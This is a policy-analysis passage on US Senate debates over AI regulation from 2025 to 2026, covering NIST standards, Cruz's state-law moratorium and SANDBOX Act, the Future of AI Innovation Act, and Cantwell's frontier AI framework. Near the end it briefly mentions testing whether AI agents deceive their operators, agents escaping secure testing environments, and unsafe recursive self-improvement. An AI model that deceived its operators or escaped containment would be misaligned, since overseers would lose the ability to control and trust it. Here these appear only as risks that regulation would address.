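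The strongest version of Cruz's worry is that companies could end up with AI regulation that Congress never voted on. A committee writes a voluntary document, NIST endorses it, and purchasing officers, courts and state legislatures gradually make it hard for companies to ignore. Large firms can send staff to the committee meetings, while start-ups often cannot. The harm would be greater if the standard came too early. Altman told Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, that a bad standard "can really set things back". He thought the industry would find the new protocol AI needed through "fits and starts". If NIST had endorsed an early guess, as it did with OSI, companies might have spent years building to the wrong design.

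Schmitt had a separate concern, that AI would end up policing opinion. He noted that recent voluntary guidance from NIST listed the spread of misinformation among the risks to watch for. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its framework. That may have satisfied Schmitt, but it also showed that a new administration can rewrite a supposedly technical document for political reasons.

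The best reply to Cruz came from a Republican, Todd Young, who asked whether other countries would adopt their own standards if the United States adopted none. Smith thought they would and cited privacy, saying that Congress never passed a national privacy law, Europe passed two, and most sizeable American companies now follow the European rules at home because it is more efficient. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing," he said, though he also warned against going too soon. His example is persuasive about the risk of waiting, but it also helps Cruz, because Smith answered a question about standards with an example about legislation.

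Cruz might also welcome NIST's work because he objects to companies having to satisfy fifty different states. When Texas and Colorado both refer to the same federal framework, a company has at least one document that helps it in both states.

### What the witnesses wrote about NIST

After the hearing, Cantwell asked all four witnesses how NIST standards helped American competitiveness and which standards they wanted. She reminded Altman of his lukewarm answer and asked him to explain it.

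His reply in the Senate Commerce Committee's record is much more positive. He wrote that China helped to write the rules for 5G mobile networks, as they were being developed, by subsidising and supporting its companies in the bodies that set the standards. He said the same was happening with AI, and that NIST could help American companies through the standards process, especially newer ones without long experience of it. OpenAI is one of those newer companies, so it would benefit directly.

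Altman then described three jobs for NIST. The first was to improve evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, and to give industry "a common vocabulary around safety and security". He also wanted it to reconcile different countries' proposed frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models, so that American products could enter new markets more easily. Finally, he thought NIST could help build agreement on technical standards for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user and may interact with websites or other agents to do so.

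His written answer does not flatly contradict his testimony, since it repeatedly uses "could" and "can," and someone can find an agency useful without thinking it indispensable. The standards for agents would still come from industry consensus, as he had told Luján they should. But on evaluations and foreign frameworks, he no longer asked NIST to wait until companies had settled matters themselves. The written answer is probably the better guide to what OpenAI wanted from NIST, because he had three weeks to prepare it and was answering Cantwell alone, whereas at the hearing he was answering a yes-or-no question in front of a chairman hostile to regulation.

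Su wrote that AMD had relied on NIST's risk framework and that customers trusted the framework because NIST had developed it in public. She would leave chip design standards to industry groups, but wanted NIST involved where national security was at stake, as in cybersecurity and tracing where chips come from. Intrator praised the Cybersecurity Framework, but said that to his knowledge CoreWeave had never formally worked with NIST.

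Smith wrote that even within the industry there was a "dearth of consensus reference points" on which AI risks were most likely and how to test for them. He suggested that NIST work out how to tell whether an evaluation is scientifically valid, and assemble sets of evaluations for government and industry to use.

Most of the standards the companies requested in writing are quite different from HTTP. Cantwell's examples at the hearing were standards that let different systems connect, and failing to comply with HTTP does not endanger the public. An evaluation of whether a model could help someone build a weapon produces a result, and people will want to know which results are acceptable. Once NIST or anyone else sets a pass mark, a legislature can require it. Cruz's suspicion therefore has more force against the standards the companies requested than against those Cantwell described at the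 hearing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) shows that by October 2026 she was herself putting testing at the centre of her proposals.

### The ten-year pause on state AI laws

Cruz ended the hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption (federal law overriding state law). Altman was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Su wanted an aligned federal approach with "really thoughtful regulation", and Intrator agreed with both. Smith, the most favourable, thought the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". He had warned against preapproval earlier that morning, and although a review need not end in a refusal, he did not explain how the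 two differed.

The witnesses had already criticised differing state rules when Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, raised them. Altman said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of regulations. Intrator worried that CoreWeave might build an expensive data centre in a state whose laws then prevented the company from making full use of it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, said the same day that "Senator Cruz is right" and called for a national policy instead of a patchwork. All of them assumed that federal rules would replace state rules, but a pause on its own would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

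Within days House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to their budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Cantwell objected that states would have to choose between protecting consumers and connecting rural areas. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned it and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the measure. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump* points out that Cruz voted against his own measure.

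The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz's compromise had collapsed by the time of the vote, and senators who liked the idea had little reason to go on record for a measure that was going to fail. Cantwell was part of the opposition, but she did not oppose preemption in general. The privacy bill she helped draft in 2024 would have overridden most state privacy laws and given consumers federal rights instead.

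### Cruz's sandbox bill

On 10 September 2025 Cruz introduced the regulatory sandbox he had promised in May. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) describes a 41-page bill that would let AI developers apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal regulations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, a waiver would last up to two years and a company could renew it for a maximum of ten. Applicants would have to explain their product's benefits, the risks they foresaw and how they would reduce them. Participants would have to disclose publicly that they were in the scheme and report any harm within 72 hours.

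Cruz presented the bill at a subcommittee hearing that day, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). He insisted that it was "not a free pass" and that conduct illegal without AI would remain illegal with it. That may be true of fraud or negligence, but a waiver is meant to let a company do something that a federal rule would otherwise forbid. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

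The bill also weakens Cruz's contrast between America and Europe. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, according to the Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*. But European sandboxes mainly offer supervised testing and advice on how to comply, while Cruz's would suspend the rules. His bill covers only federal regulations, so it would not have affected a state law like SB 1047. Cruz left state laws to a separate part of the policy framework he released the same day.

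Cantwell spoke at the same hearing and did not attack the sandbox in her opening remarks. She praised the administration's AI plan for including standards "as a way for the industry to move fast", the argument she had made in May. Cruz also praised the plan. His bill might need the kind of work she wanted from NIST. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* reports deadlines as short as 90 days for waiver decisions, and an official with that little time would need a reliable way to tell whether a company's safeguards worked. Smith had told Cantwell in written answers that the industry did not yet agree on one.

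The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. As of May 2026, LegisLetter listed no further action, even though Cruz, as chair, could have put it to a committee vote.

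## The Future of AI Innovation Act and Cantwell's later proposals

Cantwell also needed Cruz to schedule a vote on her bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. At the May 2025 hearing, she referred to it without naming it, as "a bill between myself and Senator Young" on NIST standards. The two senators had introduced it in April 2024 and would reintroduce it in February 2026.

### What the bill would do

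The bill's main purpose is to give NIST's AI institute a basis in law. The Commerce Department created the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. No statute requires the department to keep it. The current version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give NIST 90 days to establish the centre. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems.

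The text lists 17 functions for the centre. It would catalogue the tests that companies and academics already run on AI systems and find out whether those tests work, which is close to what Smith requested in his written answers. It would also support red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), develop ways to label AI-generated content, and study how to keep people from using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Other functions have little to do with testing, such as keeping a list of occupations in which AI development needs more trained workers.

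NIST would also "support and contribute to" voluntary standards for testing everything from training data to finished models. That wording is consistent with what Smith said at the hearing when he corrected Cantwell about who writes standards. A consortium of companies, academics, federal laboratories and civil society groups would advise the centre at least once a quarter.

Within a year, NIST and the Energy Department would have to set up testbeds, physical or virtual facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests. Developers could voluntarily submit their large general-purpose models. The testers would give priority to security, including whether a model can carry out cyberattacks on its own or help someone build a weapon, and could use classified facilities where necessary. The department's national laboratories are well suited to this work because some design nuclear weapons and have knowledge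 that a private company cannot legally hold. The programme would end after seven years.

The remaining provisions are mostly about research. The government would run prize competitions, called grand challenges, on problems such as quantum computing, ship propulsion and fentanyl detection, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. Federal science agencies would publish curated datasets, which could help smaller firms with little data of their own. The United States would form a coalition with allies on AI standards, a looser arrangement than Cantwell's "tech NATO". Congress's auditor would look for obstacles to AI innovation, a provision Cruz might have been expected to support.

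The bill contains no licensing scheme, mandatory testing or preemption of state law. It would give NIST no new enforcement authority, and the testbed section states that it does not require anyone to disclose information. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, accurately described the 2024 version as focused on "innovation, not regulation". The weakness of this approach is that the centre would see only what companies chose to show it, and a company with a dangerous model might have the most reason not to take part.

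### Why it failed in 2024

Cantwell called the Future of AI Innovation Act one of seven AI bills that stalled at the end of 2024, but at the hearing she described only four. The other three were a bill on AI education with Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, one on training for small businesses, and one by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican. The Klobuchar-Thune bill relied less on voluntary measures than Cantwell's. As introduced in 2023, it would have required companies using AI for the most consequential purposes to assess the risks and certify that they met federal testing standards.

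It is not clear how she arrived at seven. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) counted ten AI-related measures that the committee approved on 31 July 2024. Not everything on that day's agenda stalled, since Cruz's own bill against sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law eleven days after the 2025 hearing.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) shows that the committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote, so there is no tally of who supported it. Two days earlier, more than 45 companies and advocacy groups had sent a letter urging its passage. They warned that without the AI Safety Institute the United States "risks ceding leadership to other countries" in developing AI tests and standards, according to the committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft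 endorsed the bill that week.

The endorsements probably made Cruz more suspicious. His office titled his statement that day, a Senate Commerce Committee release, "Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI". The release summarised his argument as a warning that big technology companies and the "Radical Left" were empowering regulators at the expense of entrepreneurs. On the eve of the vote, a senior Republican aide had told Axios (2024) that there was evidence of regulatory capture, meaning industry control of its regulators, and pointed to officials who had come from technology companies.

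Cruz won several changes to the bill. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that one amendment required the president to prohibit federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". Critics told IT Brew (2024) that he was trying to undo protections in Biden's executive order on AI. He also proposed replacing the bill with a ten-year moratorium on that order and anything similar, but no other senator supported him. This was separate from the pause on state AI laws that he sought in 2025. According to the consultancy FGS Global (2024), he still said he would oppose the committee's AI bills on the Senate floor unless their sponsors changed them further.

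The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Axios (2024) reported in December that they had failed because a few Republican senators, including Cruz, would not agree. Congressional leaders usually add an unrelated measure to the defence bill only when senior members of both parties on the relevant committees agree, so Cruz had something close to a veto even though he was then in the minority. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) explains that the defence bill did include some AI provisions, but these were mainly instructions for defence agencies to run pilot programmes.

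Cantwell was therefore largely right about Cruz, but he was not the only cause of the delay. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2024, and she chaired the committee, which had to reschedule its meeting on the AI bills several times. According to the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), she reported the bill to the full Senate only on 18 December, the day Congress passed the defence bill. The House had its own bill on the subject, so the two chambers would also have had to agree on a text. The Senate bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

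Young told Axios that nobody had offered "a substantive objection" to the policy and that he was happy to rename or edit the bill. But Cruz objected to the government promoting safety guidance at all, which was a substantive objection that renaming the bill would not have resolved.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

After the 2025 hearing, Cantwell asked Altman and Smith in writing whether they supported the AI Safety Institute, which she said played "a critical role" in getting the most advanced models fully tested. Altman called OpenAI's partnership with the institute "constructive" and a good model of voluntary cooperation on national security risks. In a separate answer to Rosen, he noted that it relied on skilled technical experts in government. Smith answered yes. His reply in the Senate Commerce Committee's record uses the institute's new name, which Lutnick announced on 3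 June, five days after the answers were due, so Smith probably finished or revised it late.

Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* describes the change of name as reflecting the administration's move away from AI safety and towards rapid growth. Lutnick could make the change by announcement because no law fixed the institute's name or purpose. That is a good argument for Cantwell's bill, whatever one thinks of the administration's move, since companies are more likely to build on an agency's tests if they expect the agency to last.

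In September 2025 Cantwell tried to use the White House's AI Action Plan to revive the stalled bills. At a subcommittee hearing on the plan, she told Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, that three of the plan's recommendations matched bills the committee had already passed (Senate Commerce Committee, *U.S. Senator Maria Cantwell Q&A at Subcommittee Hearing*, 2025). These were her bill with Young on NIST standards, her education bill with Moran, and a bill to establish a national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. She said the bills "got held up" and that she was glad he would "help weigh in". Cruz had opposed the bills as an extension of Biden's policies, so it helped her that Trump's White House now recommended some of the same measures.

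Cantwell did not ask Kratsios to endorse any particular bill, and he did not endorse one. She asked whether the proposed regulatory sandboxes would make him an "AI czar" who waved a wand and said yes or no each day. Kratsios replied that those decisions belonged to the agencies, but under the bill Cruz introduced that day, companies would apply to Kratsios's office for waivers.

### The 2026 version

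Republicans controlled the Senate when the senators reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026, and Young took over as lead sponsor. Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper joined him as cosponsors. The 2024 bill eventually had nine sponsors, including Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader.

The substance had changed little. The announcement repeats most of the April 2024 summary, and one heading still refers to authorising the "NIST AI Safety Institute", although the paragraph below it is about CAISI. In its July 2024 summary, the committee had promised "rigorous testing for advanced AI models and systems", but the 2026 summary returns to the earlier language about voluntary guidelines and benchmarks. The new version has no section for Cruz's directive against guidance on equity, but one section requires audits of temporary fellows who work on AI in government, to ensure that they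 do not perform officials' duties. This may be meant to address the Republican complaint about industry influence.

The 2026 text keeps a small drafting problem that the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) had pointed out in the earlier bill. That bill told "the Director" to establish the institute without saying which director, and another section used the same title for the head of the National Science Foundation. The Future of Life Institute presumed that the senators meant the director of NIST, but recommended that they clarify it.

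Supporters ranged from business lobbies to groups worried about AI's dangers. The Software & Information Industry Association complained that Britain's equivalent of CAISI had ten times the staff and funding. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, stressed how well the bill fitted the Trump administration's plans. The Alliance for Secure AI wanted Congress to pass it and then legislate on AI's effects on workers and families. The bill has this broad support partly because it would improve the government's expertise without requiring companies to do anything.

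BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action after 19 March 2026, when the Senate ordered a corrected reprint. The bill has therefore remained in Cruz's committee without a recorded vote and will lapse again unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### The framework for frontier AI

By then Cantwell was asking for much more. On 7 October 2026 she published a framework for frontier AI, the most capable models available at a given time. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles:

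- enforceable federal safety standards for developing and deploying frontier AI
- continuous testing, review and auditing
- disclosure, oversight and consequences for violations
- partnerships between government and companies for the public good
- protection for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential AI
- American-led global cooperation on safety and security standards

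NIST would write the standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or a loss of human control. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. They would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

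Both the government and outside experts would test the models. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that officials with national security expertise might test whether a model could help design a biological weapon, while an outside group might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Penalties could be civil or criminal, but the aide said enforcement would be settled in later discussions. The framework has no legislative text and could become more than one bill.

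In May 2025 Cantwell asked for voluntary standards, chiefly to help American companies move fast and sell abroad. The framework makes standards enforceable, requires an audit before release, and adds compulsory disclosure and incident reports backed by penalties, none of which she asked for in her opening statement. The nearest precedent was the Klobuchar-Thune bill, but it would have let companies certify themselves. The framework also covers AI agents that escape from secure testing environments, whereas her written questions on safety in 2025 began with deepfakes.

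The audit requirement is very close to the prior approval that Cruz had warned about. An independent auditor rather than a government body might give the approval, but the auditor would apply government standards, and the developer would have to wait either way. Schatz had doubted that anyone on his side wanted European-style preapproval. Seventeen months later, Cantwell, his party's senior member on the committee, was proposing something similar.

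A company cannot recall copies of an open model the way it can withdraw a closed one, which is a good reason to check open models before release. Cantwell wanted separate standards for open models to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse and give their developers clear guidance. In 2025 she had spoken of "open" AI mainly as an American advantage.

If the industry still lacked the agreed tests that Smith had found missing in 2025, however, auditors could delay harmless models and pass dangerous ones. The Future of AI Innovation Act would help by having NIST find out which tests work. Passing that bill first would make the framework more credible, but testing would stay voluntary in the meantime.

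Others made similar proposals. A House bill of July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed organisations to assess their safeguards, and would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its reporting rules (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for the government to strengthen CAISI as its main institution for frontier safety, which went well beyond Altman's lukewarm answer about NIST at the hearing.

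### State law, the Senate talks and China

None of the six principles settles whether federal standards would override state laws. Stiffler (2026) noted in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that states, companies and the White House were already pursuing separate efforts. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) disagreed in its own frontier AI proposals, arguing that states should keep their full authority until Congress puts a strong federal framework into effect. It also warned that principles alone seldom make useful legislative text, a criticism that applies to Cantwell's framework.

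By leaving preemption open, Cantwell kept something to bargain with. In March 2026 she had said she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works", without endorsing the White House's proposals. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) treated this as the first credible sign that bipartisan negotiations were possible. She had been the lead Democratic negotiator when Republicans twice tried to override state AI laws in 2025. Republicans would need at least seven Democratic votes to pass a national law in the Senate.

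By October, though, Thune, now the majority leader, was working on an AI bill without her. Cruz had said he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard that dealt with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He did not say what the judges would do, but the idea differed from his position in 2025, when he objected even to guidance. The Senate negotiators' draft, which pairs preemption of state laws with a federal power to block unsafe models, would go further. Both the draft and Cantwell's framework allow for stopping a model's release, so preemption may be harder to agree on than the principle of federal safety checks.

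In September 2026 Cantwell also called for an agreement on AI between the United States and China. At the 2025 hearing she had discussed China as a competitor to beat and a country to keep chips from. The two positions are compatible, since rivals can agree on limits while competing, and American safety rules would not stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model. But her bill would bar organisations under the Chinese government's control from using CAISI's resources, so any joint testing with them would need another arrangement.
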